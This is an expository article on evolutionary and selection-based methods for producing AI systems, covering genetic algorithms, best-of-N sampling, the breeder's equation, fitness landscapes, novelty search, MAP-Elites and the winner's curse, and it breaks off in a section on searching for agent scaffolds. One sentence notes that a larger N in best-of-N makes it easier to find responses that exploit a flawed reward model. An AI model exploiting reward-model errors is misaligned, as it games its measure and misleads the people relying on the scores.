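# Evolutionary and selection-based methods for producing AI systems: when they work and when they fail

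## How selection-based search works

Selection-based search produces a design, a program or an AI system by generating many candidates, scoring each one and keeping those that score highest. Most versions then build the next candidates from the ones they kept. Engineers use such methods on antennas and factory schedules. AI researchers use them on the weights of neural networks, source code, instructions for language models, and finished models. Methods that build new candidates from old ones are called evolutionary computation because their inventors took the scheme from biology. Plant and animal breeding is an older, related practice, and breeders have a simple equation for how much one round of selection can achieve.

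### The evolutionary loop

Mitchell's *Genetic Algorithms* (1995) illustrates the procedure with a robot that must get through a maze in at most 100 moves. Two bits encode each move (00 for backward, 01 for left, 10 for forward, 11 for right), so a string of 200 bits encodes a complete route. There are about 10^60 such strings, far too many to try one by one. Each string is a candidate, and the strings the computer holds at one time are the population.

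The search begins with a population of random strings. An evaluator, which can be a simulation, runs the robot along each route and gives a higher score, called "fitness", the closer the robot stops to the exit. The program then picks parents, favoring those with high scores, and applies variation operators to them. Crossover, a form of recombination, exchanges parts of two parents. If the program cuts 10000100 and 11111111 after the third bit and swaps the tails, it gets 10011111 and 11100100. Mutation flips bits at random, usually with a very small probability for each bit, such as one in a thousand. The offspring replace the old population, the evaluator scores them, and the cycle repeats. According to Mitchell, a run usually lasts 50 to 500 or more of these cycles, called generations.

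Programmers have several rules for picking parents. A common one is tournament selection: draw k candidates at random and let the one with the highest score become a parent. With that rule, a complete genetic algorithm fits into a few lines:

```
population = M random candidates
repeat for G generations:
    score every candidate in population
    offspring = empty list
    while offspring holds fewer than M candidates:
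        a = tournament(population, k)
        b = tournament(population, k)
        child = mutate(recombine(a, b))
        add child to offspring
    population = offspring
return the highest-scoring candidate found so far

tournament(population, k):
    draw k candidates at random
    return the one with the highest score
```

The number k sets the selection pressure, or how strongly selection favours high scores. At k = 1, parents are chosen at random. In a population of 100, the best candidate wins one tournament in 50 at k = 2 and one in 10 at k = 10. The candidate in 51st place wins about one tournament in 100 at k = 2, but only about one in 8,400 at k = 10, so its traits soon vanish. A tournament also needs only a ranking, which helps when an evaluator can tell which of two candidates is better but cannot give either a meaningful score.

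Eiben and Smith point out in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* that only two components of an evolutionary algorithm depend on the problem: the translation from the stored string to the candidate solution it represents, and the function that computes the score. The selection rule uses only the score. This makes the algorithm easy to reuse on other problems, but it also means that anything the designers leave out of the score has no influence on which candidates survive.

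### Best-of-N, or selection without inheritance

The simplest selection method leaves out the loop. In best-of-N, the computer draws N independent candidates, scores them and returns the winner:

```
for i = 1 to N:
    candidate[i] = a fresh draw from the generator
    score[i] = evaluate(candidate[i])
return the candidate with the highest score
```

Developers use selection-based search mainly on the answers of language models. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines the procedure formally. Given a prompt x, the model independently draws responses y₁, …, y_N from the same distribution. A reward model r, which stands in for human preferences or a check of correctness, gives each response a score r(x, yᵢ), and the procedure returns the response with the highest score. A larger N raises the expected reward but takes more computing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives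 4 to 64 as the typical range of N and reports that N = 64 improves win rate by 10–20% over greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next piece of text.

Each response is drawn without using the earlier ones, which limits the quality of the responses this method can find. The chance that at least one of N responses falls in the best 1% of what the model can produce is 1 − 0.99^N, which is about 4% for N = 4 and 47% for N = 64. Finding a one-in-a-million response takes roughly a million draws.

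Inheritance can greatly reduce that number. Suppose the aim is to find one particular string of 20 bits, and the score counts the correct bits. Independent random draws hit the string on average once in 2^20 (1,048,576) attempts. A search with inheritance could instead start with half the bits wrong, flip one randomly chosen bit per attempt, and keep the flip only if the score rises. It would need about 59 attempts on average. This reduction depends on the score rising with every correct bit. If only the complete string earned a point, keeping a parent would bring no advantage.

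Best-of-N also leaves the generator unchanged. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses this to distinguish it from rejection sampling, in which developers train the model further on the winning responses. If they then repeat the process with the retrained model, the winners of one round shape the candidates of the next, so the procedure has inheritance, unlike best-of-N.

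### The contrast with gradient descent

Most neural networks in use today got their weights from gradient descent, which adjusts a single set of weights. An objective function measures the error, and calculus gives the slope of that error for each weight, meaning how much the error would change if that weight moved slightly. The training program moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats. For a network with a billion weights, each such calculation gives a billion slopes, whereas scoring a candidate in selection-based search gives one number, with no indication of which part of the candidate earned it. So selection is usually wasteful where good slopes are available.

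Slopes are available only if the objective is differentiable, which roughly means that it changes smoothly as the weights change. The maze score doesn't change smoothly, because flipping one bit makes the robot turn left where it used to go forward, with no position in between. The same holds for a program that either passes or fails a test, and for the number of layers in a network. Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, list non-differentiable, noisy and shifting objectives among the features that make optimisation hard. They explain that the traditional response is to replace the real problem with a simplified model that mathematics can handle, at the risk that the model's solution may not solve the original problem. An evolutionary search can work on the original problem directly because it needs only a score.

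Selection-based search needs many trials. Eiben and Smith concede that evolution is slow, though the evaluations can run in parallel, and they report conflicting evidence on when it is worth using. In a systematic comparison on synthetic test problems, mathematical programming did better when few evaluations were allowed, and an evolutionary method did better when more were allowed. A book based on years of industrial applications came to nearly the opposite view, that evolution strategies (methods that perturb a vector of parameters at random and move it towards the perturbations that scored well) are best suited to problems where only a few evaluations are possible. Eiben and Smith also caution that the result is an approximation, and that the search may return an excellent candidate without anyone being able to tell whether a better one exists.

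### Origins and present uses

Bäck and colleagues trace the idea to work in the late 1950s, which lacked the computing power to get far. In the 1960s and 1970s, several groups developed it independently. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel in Germany devised evolution strategies to find good parameter settings for engineering problems, many of them experimental. At the University of Michigan, John Holland wanted to understand adaptation in nature and bring its mechanisms into computers. His 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* gave genetic algorithms their theoretical framework. Lawrence Fogel's evolutionary programming aimed at artificial intelligence from the start. He evolved simple abstract machines to predict the next symbol in a sequence. John Koza's genetic programming, set out in a 1992 book, applied selection to executable computer programs. The branches had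 little contact until the early 1990s, when they merged into one field.

Researchers in AI now put a wide range of things under selection:

- Weights and whole models. Besides evolving the weights of one network, researchers merge several trained models into a new one. *T-GADE* (2026) describes this as a search over the weights and over the flow of information among the models.
- Architectures and learning algorithms. AutoML-Zero, a system of 2020, evolved machine-learning algorithms as code.
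- Programs. In program evolution, a language model writes the variations, as in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) places these systems in a line that starts with Koza.
- Prompts, the written instructions for a language model. EvoPrompt evolves them, and Promptbreeder also evolves the instructions by which it mutates them. Rainbow Teaming searches for prompts that make a model misbehave.
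- Pipelines of several language-model calls, each with its own instruction. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) examines GEPA, in which a model criticises its own wrong outputs and rewrites the instruction responsible, while a merge operator combines two candidates that share an ancestor.
- Agents, meaning language models that use tools and act over many steps. Some rewrite their own code, and Group-Evolving Agents treats an entire group as the unit of selection.

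When a language model rewrites a faulty instruction, the rewrite serves as the mutation step, though it is very different from flipping a random bit. The evaluator still scores the result, and the selection rule still acts on that score.

### The breeder's equation

How far one round of selection moves a population depends on two quantities, which quantitative geneticists combine in the breeder's equation:

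R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the mean of the selected parents minus the mean of the population they came from. The response, R, is the mean of the offspring minus that same population mean. The heritability, h², lies between 0 and 1, and *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* defines it as the fraction of the change within a generation that is passed on to the next.

If a population has a mean score of 50 and the selected parents average 60, S is 10. With a heritability of 0.3, the response is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the next generation averages 53. The next generation does not inherit the other seven points of the parents' lead. In cattle, those points might have come from good pasture. In a search over programs, they might have come from a lucky draw of test cases or from a feature that the next mutation destroys.

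Stricter selection raises S, with diminishing returns. According to *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on the equation, the best 25% of a normally distributed population average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, and the best 5% average 2.06. If the parents in the example were the best 25%, the best 5% would average about 66. Their offspring would average about 55, less than two points above the offspring of the best 25%.

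In nature, the response to selection is often small. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date*, a study of red deer, found that females that gave birth earlier had more lifetime breeding success. The selection differential was −1.37 days and the heritability 0.17, which gives a predicted shift of about a quarter of a day earlier per generation. Experimenters can also estimate heritability after the fact by dividing the response by the selection differential (R/S), as *Artificial selection reveals complex genetic architecture of shoot branching* does for ten generations of a small flowering plant. Anyone who evolves programs or agents could make the same check by comparing how far the selected parents score above their generation's average with how far their offspring score above that same average.

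The equation shows three ways selection can fail. If all candidates are alike, the selected parents are no better than the rest, and S is zero. If the candidates differ only in luck, S can be large while R is still zero. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, works through this case for a population without genetic variance: the selected parents have a higher mean, but their offspring's mean returns to that of the original population. If the parents are truly better but the variation operator scrambles whatever made them so, as crossover might by cutting a working function in half, the offspring also gain nothing.

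The equation's predictions have limits, which matter more for software than for cattle. It assumes that offspring values depend linearly on parent values, which holds if the underlying distributions are normal. Houchmandzadeh gives an example with a two-peaked distribution of genotypes in which the ratio R/S changes with how strict selection is. The equation also assumes that the mean would not change without selection. A random edit to a working program is more likely to break it than to improve it, so an evolving population of programs would get worse without selection, and part of the selection in each generation offsets that loss. Even in breeding, the equation predicts well for only the first few generations, because selection changes the variation it acts on.

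### Three meanings of "reliable"

Someone who calls a selection method reliable may be talking about the search, about the measurement, or about what the measurement stands for.

A search is repeatable if separate runs regularly reach high scores. For example, the maze search is repeatable if nine of ten runs find a route to the exit. A single high-scoring run is weak evidence of repeatability because chance affects every step. Mitchell notes that two runs with different random seeds will generally differ in their detailed behaviour, which is why researchers often report averages over many runs.

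A score is repeatable if a candidate gets about the same score when the evaluator measures it again. A real robot's wheels slip, so the same 200 bits may take it to the exit in one run and into a wall in the next. The breeder's equation describes the consequence for offspring. Best-of-N has no offspring, but it has a similar problem, because the highest-scoring of 64 candidates probably owes part of its lead to luck and will tend to score lower on a second test.

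A score is valid if it reflects the quality the designers wanted. If the maze evaluator measures straight-line distance to the exit, a robot that stops in a dead end just across a wall from the exit earns a nearly perfect score every time but never gets out. More search does not help and may do harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its main title with the textbook, notes that in best-of-N, a larger N can make it easier to find responses that exploit a flawed reward model's errors.

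## Which problems selection can climb, and why diversity matters

An evolutionary search is worth running only if the offspring of a high-scoring candidate tend to score better than candidates drawn at random. This depends on the fitness landscape, which consists of each candidate's score and the other candidates that the variation operator can reach from it. For 100-bit strings, the same simple algorithm needs about a thousand evaluations on one landscape and around 10^30 on another.

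### The no free lunch theorem

Averaged over all possible problems, every search algorithm performs equally well. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved this for a finite set X of candidates and a finite set Y of scores. A problem, in their terms, is a function f that gives each candidate a score, so there are |Y|^|X| problems. An algorithm a is a rule that looks at the candidates it has already tried, and their scores, and picks a new one. After m evaluations it has produced a sequence d of m scores. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂ and any sequence d, the theorem states:

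Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here P is the probability that the algorithm produces d on the function f, and the sum runs over every possible f. So any measure of success computed from the scores, such as the best score after m evaluations, has the same average for both algorithms. The result also holds for algorithms that make random choices.

A case with three candidates, A, B and C, and scores of 0 or 1 shows why. There are eight possible functions that assign scores to the candidates. If an algorithm tries A and gets a 1, four functions remain possible. B scores 1 in two of them, and C also scores 1 in two, so the first result gives no reason to prefer either. The same is true of larger sets of candidates, because the full set of functions contains every continuation of a sequence of scores equally often. Averaged over all functions, an algorithm that climbs hills therefore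 finds the highest point no sooner than one that descends them, and random search does as well as both.

The proof counts only candidates that the algorithm has not tried before, so it ignores repeats and computing time. More importantly, it gives every function the same weight, and most functions in the full set are tables of unrelated numbers, unlike the problems engineers usually face. In the maze from the previous section, two routes that differ only in their last move end close together and get similar scores. In a typical function from the full set, those two scores would be unrelated.

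Wolpert and Macready agree that practical problems are not uniformly distributed. But they argue that the existence of structure doesn't by itself justify a choice of algorithm. Someone has to know what the structure is and pick an algorithm that uses it. A similar theorem holds when averaging over all possible distributions of problems, so knowing only that real problems have some structure isn't enough to favour one algorithm over another. They also warn against generalising from a few test problems, since an algorithm that beats random search on one class of problems must do worse than random search on the rest. Evolutionary search relies on one kind of structure, in which small changes to a good candidate often lead to better ones. The theorem doesn't show how common that structure is in practical problems.

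### Three landscapes and their cost

The simplest evolutionary algorithm makes it possible to calculate how long the search takes on different landscapes. It is called the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm because it keeps one parent and makes one child at a time. It copies the parent, flips each of the n bits independently with probability 1/n, so that one bit flips on average, and keeps the child if it scores at least as high as the parent.

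The landscape OneMax gives one point for each 1 in the string. Suppose i bits are still 0. The child improves if exactly one of those bits flips and the other n − 1 bits stay as they are, which has probability

i · (1/n) · (1 − 1/n)^(n−1) ≥ i/(e·n).

The inequality holds because (1 − 1/n)^(n−1) is never below 1/e. The average wait for the next improvement is therefore at most e·n/i evaluations. Adding up the waits from i = n down to i = 1 gives e·n·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), whose leading term, e·n·ln n, is about 1,250 evaluations for n = 100. The true average is somewhat lower, since a random start already has about half the bits right and some mutations fix two bits at once. Much of the time goes into the end of the search, where the last bit alone takes about 270 evaluations.

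A Jump function has the same slope, but with a gap just before the top. With a gap of k = 5 bits and n = 100, the score rises with the number of 1s up to 95. Strings with 96 to 99 1s score worse than any string before the gap, and the string of all 1s scores best. The search climbs quickly to 95 1s and then rejects every child that lands in the gap. It can finish only if the five remaining 0s all flip at once and no other bit flips, which has probability (1/n)^k · (1 − 1/n)^(n−k). The average wait is about e·n^k, or 2.7 × 10^10 evaluations.

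In the third landscape, the needle in a haystack, one string scores 1 and all others score 0. The (1+1) algorithm accepts every child and wanders until it hits the needle by chance, which takes on the order of 2^100 evaluations. No other algorithm can do much better without knowing where the needle is, because even one that never repeats a string has to try half of all strings on average.

| Landscape, n = 100 | Leading cost | Evaluations | Time at 1,000 evaluations per second |
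|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | e·n·ln n | 1,250 | about 1 second |
| Jump, gap of 5 bits | e·n^5 | 2.7 × 10^10 | about 10 months |
| Needle in a haystack | 2^n | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^19 years |

Each additional bit in the gap multiplies the number of attempts needed by 100. But the width of a gap depends on the variation operator. Two parents might each have 95 ones, with their 0s in different places. A crossover that copies each bit at random from one parent or the other produces a child of all 1s if it picks the 1 in all ten places where the parents differ, which happens on average once in 2^10 = 1,024 attempts. This works only while the population still contains two such different parents. A language model that rewrites several lines of a program in one edit can also cross gaps that would stop single-character mutations, and pretrained weights may start a search at a point with more useful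 changes nearby.

### Mutation rates that destroy inheritance

A variation operator can also change too much. In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurately a molecule has to copy itself for selection to preserve it. Suppose that the best sequence has L bits and makes σ times as many copies of itself as its competitors do. If each bit mutates with probability p, a copy is free of errors with probability (1 − p)^L. The sequence persists only if

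σ · (1 − p)^L > 1,

which for small p means roughly p·L < ln σ. Beyond this error threshold, mutation ruins copies of the best sequence faster than selection multiplies them, and the population drifts away from it even though it still scores highest.

Ordinary settings can be close to the threshold. In a population of 100 strings of 100 bits, the best candidate wins about two of 100 tournaments when each tournament has k = 2 candidates. If each winner leaves one child and mutation flips each bit with probability 1/100, only 37% of the children are exact copies. The best candidate then leaves 0.7 exact copies on average, so the search will probably lose it within a few generations. With k = 10, it wins about ten tournaments and leaves 3.7 exact copies. Eigen's model often overstates the problem because it gives all the other candidates the same low fitness. On a landscape like OneMax, a copy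 with one error is nearly as good as the original.

Programmers can avoid the loss by keeping the best candidate until a child does at least as well, as the (1+1) algorithm does, but a high mutation rate still wastes attempts. Suppose one bit of 100 is still wrong. With an average of one flip per child, a child that fixes this bit without changing any others appears once in 270 attempts. With five flips per child, it appears once in 3,200 attempts, and with ten, once in 340,000. In terms of the breeder's equation, a high mutation rate lowers heritability. If each bit flips with probability one half, the child is random regardless of its parent, and the search becomes best-of-N.

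### Deceptive scores and premature convergence

On some landscapes the score has a clear slope that leads away from the goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) calls a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable time by following the score. The paper's example is the woven finger trap, a toy that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To get free, they first have to push their fingers together, which would be penalised by a score that measured how far apart the fingers are.

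Deception does the most damage when all candidates are in the same part of the search space. Selection tends to cause this, because copies of an early leader crowd out everything else. In the population of 100 without mutation, tournaments with k = 10 would on average fill over 99% of the slots with copies of the best candidate within three generations, and tournaments with k = 2 would do so within nine. Researchers call this premature convergence if it happens before the search has found a good region. Recombination then swaps identical parts, and the selection differential in the breeder's equation falls towards zero.

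*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes earlier work on simulated soft robots. Evolution produced many different body shapes across runs, but most shapes within a run were similar because the search found one local peak and then explored designs around it. Evolution also rarely used a stiff, bone-like material that was available to the robots, even though the researchers tried many settings and environments to encourage its use. They could have rewarded the material directly, but it is hard to know in advance how large such a reward should be.

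The traditional remedies restrict who competes with whom. Fitness sharing makes similar candidates compete with one another, which pushes the population into distant parts of the search space. Hierarchical fair competition makes candidates compete with others that have similar scores, so a new candidate does not have to beat the best ones immediately. Some researchers instead design a sequence of easier tasks that leads up to the real one, but they need to know the intermediate steps to do this. Lehman and Stanley object that restricting competition does not fix the misleading score. If local peaks are everywhere, or if very different genomes produce the same behaviour, a diverse population can still get stuck.

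### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley went further and removed the goal from the score altogether. In novelty search, a candidate scores highly if it behaves differently from candidates that came before. The designers choose how to describe a behaviour and how to measure the distance between two behaviours. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

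The neighbours μᵢ come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates that were highly novel when they first appeared. The archive keeps the search from going back and forth between the same behaviours. The program still checks whether a candidate has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop.

Their main test was a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends that lead close to the goal. A neural network steered the robot using six sensors for the distance to obstacles and four for the direction of the goal. The networks came from NEAT, an evolutionary method that starts with small networks and adds nodes and connections over the generations. The experiment compared three scoring methods under the same NEAT settings. The first rewarded robots for ending near the goal, measured by straight-line distance, the second rewarded them for ending where few robots had ended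 before, and the third assigned scores at random. Each run could use up to 250,000 evaluations.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and the goal-directed search needed 56,334. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than assigning scores at random. (A later passage in the paper gives four successes for the goal-directed search instead of three, but the conclusion is the same.) The goal-directed runs did have some protection for diversity, because NEAT shields networks with unusual structures from direct competition. But different structures apparently did not help when the robots kept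 ending up in the same dead ends.

The result is strong evidence that a deceptive score can be worse than no goal at all, but the researchers had designed the hard maze to be deceptive. Scoring robots by their remaining distance along the corridors would have removed the deception, but required knowing the route. Novelty search also relied on a well-chosen description of behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. That description does not distinguish a robot in a dead end beside the goal from one at the same distance on a path that leads there. Coarse descriptions did less harm. When the researchers divided the maze into a four-by-four grid and recorded only the robot's final square, the search took about three times as many evaluations but still found solutions.

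The standard objection to novelty search is that there may be too many ways to be different. Mouret and Clune write that it does not work well in very large behaviour spaces, which led other researchers to combine novelty with performance. Results from the maze with two missing walls support this. Robots could leave the maze and keep reaching new places outside without learning anything about corridors, and novelty search succeeded in only 5% of runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal was not a good alternative either, since it succeeded in 2% of runs, which is not a significant difference.

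Another test seems to contradict the objection. In the enclosed hard maze, Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its path, or 400 numbers, and novelty search did about as well as before. They suggest that NEAT helped, because it tries simple networks before complex ones and so produces simple behaviours before chaotic ones. The walls probably helped too, because robots could reach new places only by getting around obstacles, even though the description allowed an enormous number of paths. In the open maze, the description had only two numbers, but robots could keep reaching new places without getting around anything. Whether novelty search will work therefore seems to depend less on the number of dimensions than on how many new behaviours are easy to produce but useless.

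### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity algorithms still use a score, but candidates compete only with others of the same kind. Mouret and Clune explain the most popular of these algorithms, MAP-Elites, with robot designs. The user chooses a score, such as speed, and a few features of interest, such as height and weight. The program divides each feature into intervals, producing a grid with one cell for each combination. Each cell holds at most one design, the fastest found so far in that height and weight range.

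```
archive = grid of empty cells
repeat until the budget is spent:
    if fewer than G candidates exist so far:
        child = random candidate
    else:
        parent = occupant of a randomly chosen filled cell
        child = mutate(parent)
    measure the child's score and features
    cell = the cell that matches those features
    if cell is empty or child scores higher than its occupant:
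        put child into cell
return archive
```

The archive is also the population, since all later parents come from it. A tall, heavy and slow robot stays in it until the search finds a faster robot of the same height and weight. Small, fast robots cannot replace it, so copies of one early leader cannot fill the archive. Some cells may remain empty, either because no robot of that height and weight is possible or because the search never finds one.

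Suppose a search on the Jump function has one cell for each number of 1s. A string with 96 ones scores worse than its parent with 95, but it survives because its cell is empty. The search can then cross the rest of the gap one bit at a time. At most 101 cells are filled, so the chance of picking the string with the most 1s is at least 1/101, and the chance of then flipping just one of its i remaining 0s is at least i/(e·n). From a random start, the search therefore reaches the top within about 124,000 evaluations on average, compared with 2.7 × 10^10 for the (1+1) algorithm.

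This works because of the choice of features. If the cells sorted strings by their first two bits, a string with 96 ones would compete with a string with 95 for the same cell and lose, and MAP-Elites would also be stuck at the gap. The designers have to know something about the structure of the problem and build it into the algorithm, as Wolpert and Macready require.

### When diversity provably helps

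In *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) proved that MAP-Elites can outperform the (μ+1) evolutionary algorithm even when the goal is a single good solution. The (μ+1) algorithm keeps μ candidates, mutates one chosen at random, and replaces the worst if the child is better. They gave both algorithms the same mutation operator and set μ to the number of cells, so the algorithms differed only in whether a child competes within its cell or against the whole population.

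The first problem is to choose at most k of n items when additional items bring diminishing returns, as with sensors that cover overlapping areas. MAP-Elites has one cell for each number of chosen items. It finds a selection worth at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible one, in an average time that grows no faster than n²(log n + k). No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio for this class of problems.

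The proof divides the search into two stages. In the first, mutations remove one item at a time until the archive contains the empty selection. Each smaller selection enters the archive because its cell is still empty. In the second, mutations add items one at a time. Because of diminishing returns, there is always a single item that closes at least 1/k of the gap between the current value and the optimum. Adding it produces a selection in the next cell, and the archive keeps that selection or one at least as good. Each step takes at most e·n·(n+1) evaluations on average. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the optimum, which is less than 1/e.

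The researchers constructed a case in which the (μ+1) algorithm needs exponential time on average to get much beyond half the optimum. It is a network with two groups of points, in which every point in one group is linked to every point in the other. If the groups have 105 and 195 points, and the task is to choose 105 points that touch as many links as possible, the whole smaller group touches all 20,475 links. Any 105 points from the larger group touch 11,025, or 54%. Swapping one to 14 of them for points from the smaller group reduces the number of links touched. A population made up entirely of selections from the larger group can therefore improve only through a mutation that flips at least 30 bits at once.

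We can infer little about a typical run from the exponential average running time, because the proof multiplies the tiny probability of one route into the trap by a waiting time long enough to outweigh it. Typical runs face a different obstacle. A random string selects about half the points, which is over the limit, and Qian and colleagues give every selection over the limit a score of −1. These identical scores give the (μ+1) algorithm no guidance, while MAP-Elites can still fill its cells with smaller and smaller selections. Part of MAP-Elites' advantage in this example therefore comes from the way invalid candidates are scored.

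Their second problem, set cover, gives a more convincing example. The task is to cover m elements with sets of the lowest total weight. In the constructed case, one heavy set covers everything at a weight of 2^n, and n − 1 light sets cover one element each at a weight of 1. The best solution is all the light sets, with a total weight of n − 1. But any collection that contains the heavy set beats every incomplete collection, because missing elements carry a large penalty. Ordinary selection would keep the heavy set and then remove the light ones, since they only add weight. Once only the heavy set is left, escaping requires all n bits to flip at once, which takes n^n evaluations on average. MAP-Elites has a cell for each number of covered elements, so it keeps light but incomplete collections and can extend them one set at a time. For set cover in general, Qian and colleagues prove that MAP-Elites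 gets within a factor of ln m + 1 of the lowest weight in polynomial time.

In both proofs, MAP-Elites succeeds by imitating a greedy algorithm, which adds the most useful item at each step. Anyone who knew that greedy steps work could run the greedy algorithm directly and avoid most of the evaluations. The proofs show that an archive can preserve intermediate steps that competition on the score would eliminate. But they don't show how to choose features when nobody knows the intermediate steps, which is usually the case when engineers turn to evolutionary search.

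Experiments suggest that simple features can still work in such cases. Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to decide whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained a particular kind of pattern. Their method, MAP-Elites, sorted the networks by total connection cost and by modularity (how clearly their connections fell into separate groups). Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites found better networks than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling and a method that combined novelty with local competition. Even the single best network in each run was better with MAP-Elites, although the ordinary algorithm selected only for performance. Mouret and Clune called the paper an early draft with preliminary data, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

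They also traced the ancestry of some of the best networks. Most parents came from nearby cells, but the complete lineages of four randomly chosen networks passed through many regions of the map. An ancestor useful for one region often came from another, where a search for the best network overall might have discarded it. *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, a 2020 review, also lists handling problems with very sparse scores or many local peaks among the strengths of such methods.

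*Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) notes that MAP-Elites needs a great many evaluations to provide these benefits. With ten intervals per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. The paper proposes reducing the number of evaluations by using what the occupants of different cells have in common, since high-performing candidates with different behaviours often lie in the same small part of the search space. On landscapes where the score already leads to the goal, the archive mainly slows the search down. On OneMax, for example, the (1+1) algorithm always works on its best string, while MAP-Elites with a nearly full map picks its best string only about once in 100 attempts.

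## Choosing the best candidate from noisy scores

When scores are noisy, part of the winner's lead is due to luck, so the winner is usually not as good as its score suggests. With the same amount of noise, trying more candidates makes this overestimate larger.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate may be unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over many measurements. But an option is more likely to come first when its error is positive, so the winning estimates are too high on average.

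If three candidates are equally good and each score contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner's score is on average 0.85 points too high. This excess is smaller if the candidates differ in quality, because the best one often wins without luck. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three candidates with evenly spaced true values. With a spacing of 1 point, the best candidate wins 73% of the time and the average excess is 0.54 points. With a spacing of 3 points, it wins 98% of the time and the excess is 0.07. For the 1-point spacing, the original paper reported an excess of only 0.22 because of an error in the simulation.

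### The expected maximum and the shrinkage formula

When N candidates are equally good and their scores have normally distributed noise, the winner's score is too high by an average of e_N standard deviations of the noise, where e_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

| N | 2 | 3 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e_N | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.25 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.85 |

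A short argument shows why the numbers grow so slowly. Let M be the maximum of the draws X₁, …, X_N. For any t > 0,

e^(t·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)] ≤ E[e^(tX₁)] + … + E[e^(tX_N)] = N·e^(t²/2).

Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N), so e_N is at most √(2 ln N).

Candidates usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose true quality T has mean m and standard deviation τ, and each score X adds independent noise with standard deviation σ. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate of a candidate's quality is

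E[T | X] = m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) · (X − m).

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. The formula is called shrinkage because it pulls every score towards the mean.

If the true quality of 50 candidates has a standard deviation of 1 point and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²) = 3.16 points. The winner therefore appears 2.25 × 3.16 = 7.1 points above average. The shrinkage factor is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so the winner's true quality is only about 0.7 points above average. The candidate with the highest true quality is about 2.25 points above average, so selection has captured less than a third of the available improvement. With 1,000 candidates, the winner would appear 10.2 points above average, but its true quality would be 1.0 point above. If the winner passed on its true quality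 in full, the factor of 0.1 would be the heritability in the breeder's equation.

Shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged if the evaluator has measured all candidates equally often. Otherwise, it can reverse the order of two candidates. In the same example, a candidate with a single score 6 points above average has its estimate shrunk to 0.6 points above, while one whose nine scores average 3 points above has its estimate shrunk to 1.5.

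To estimate the shrinkage factor, developers can score every candidate twice and compute the correlation between the two rounds. But the estimate of a winner's quality can still be wrong if the assumed distribution is wrong. For example, the formula shrinks the score of a real breakthrough as heavily as the score of a candidate that got lucky. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) addresses this by giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor, so the model can correct some results less than others.

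Noise causes lasting harm in an evolutionary search that keeps its best candidate until a child scores at least as high, as the (1+1) algorithm does. Suppose the winner above becomes the parent and keeps its recorded score of 7.1. A child that is truly one point better than the parent is 1.7 points above average, so noise must raise its score by at least 5.4 points for it to replace the parent. This happens about once in 28 attempts. Scoring the parent again in every generation removes this obstacle but requires an extra evaluation each time.

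### An experiment with agent scaffolds

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports the same effect in a comparison of automated methods for designing agents. The methods searched for scaffolds, programs that arrange several calls to a language model. Each scaffold had to help GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, answer questions from the AIME, an American mathematics contest with 30 questions each year, using at most ten calls per question. The search scored candidates on a validation set, the 2024 questions, which each scaffold answered three times. The researchers then tested the winners on the 2025 questions, which are newer than the model's training data.

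The researchers compared three searches. Two were program-evolution systems: ADAS, which could make up to 90 evaluations, and ShinkaEvolve, which made about 60. The third was best-of-N, with 50 independently written scaffolds. For comparison, they wrote a majority vote by hand, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and returns the most frequent answer.

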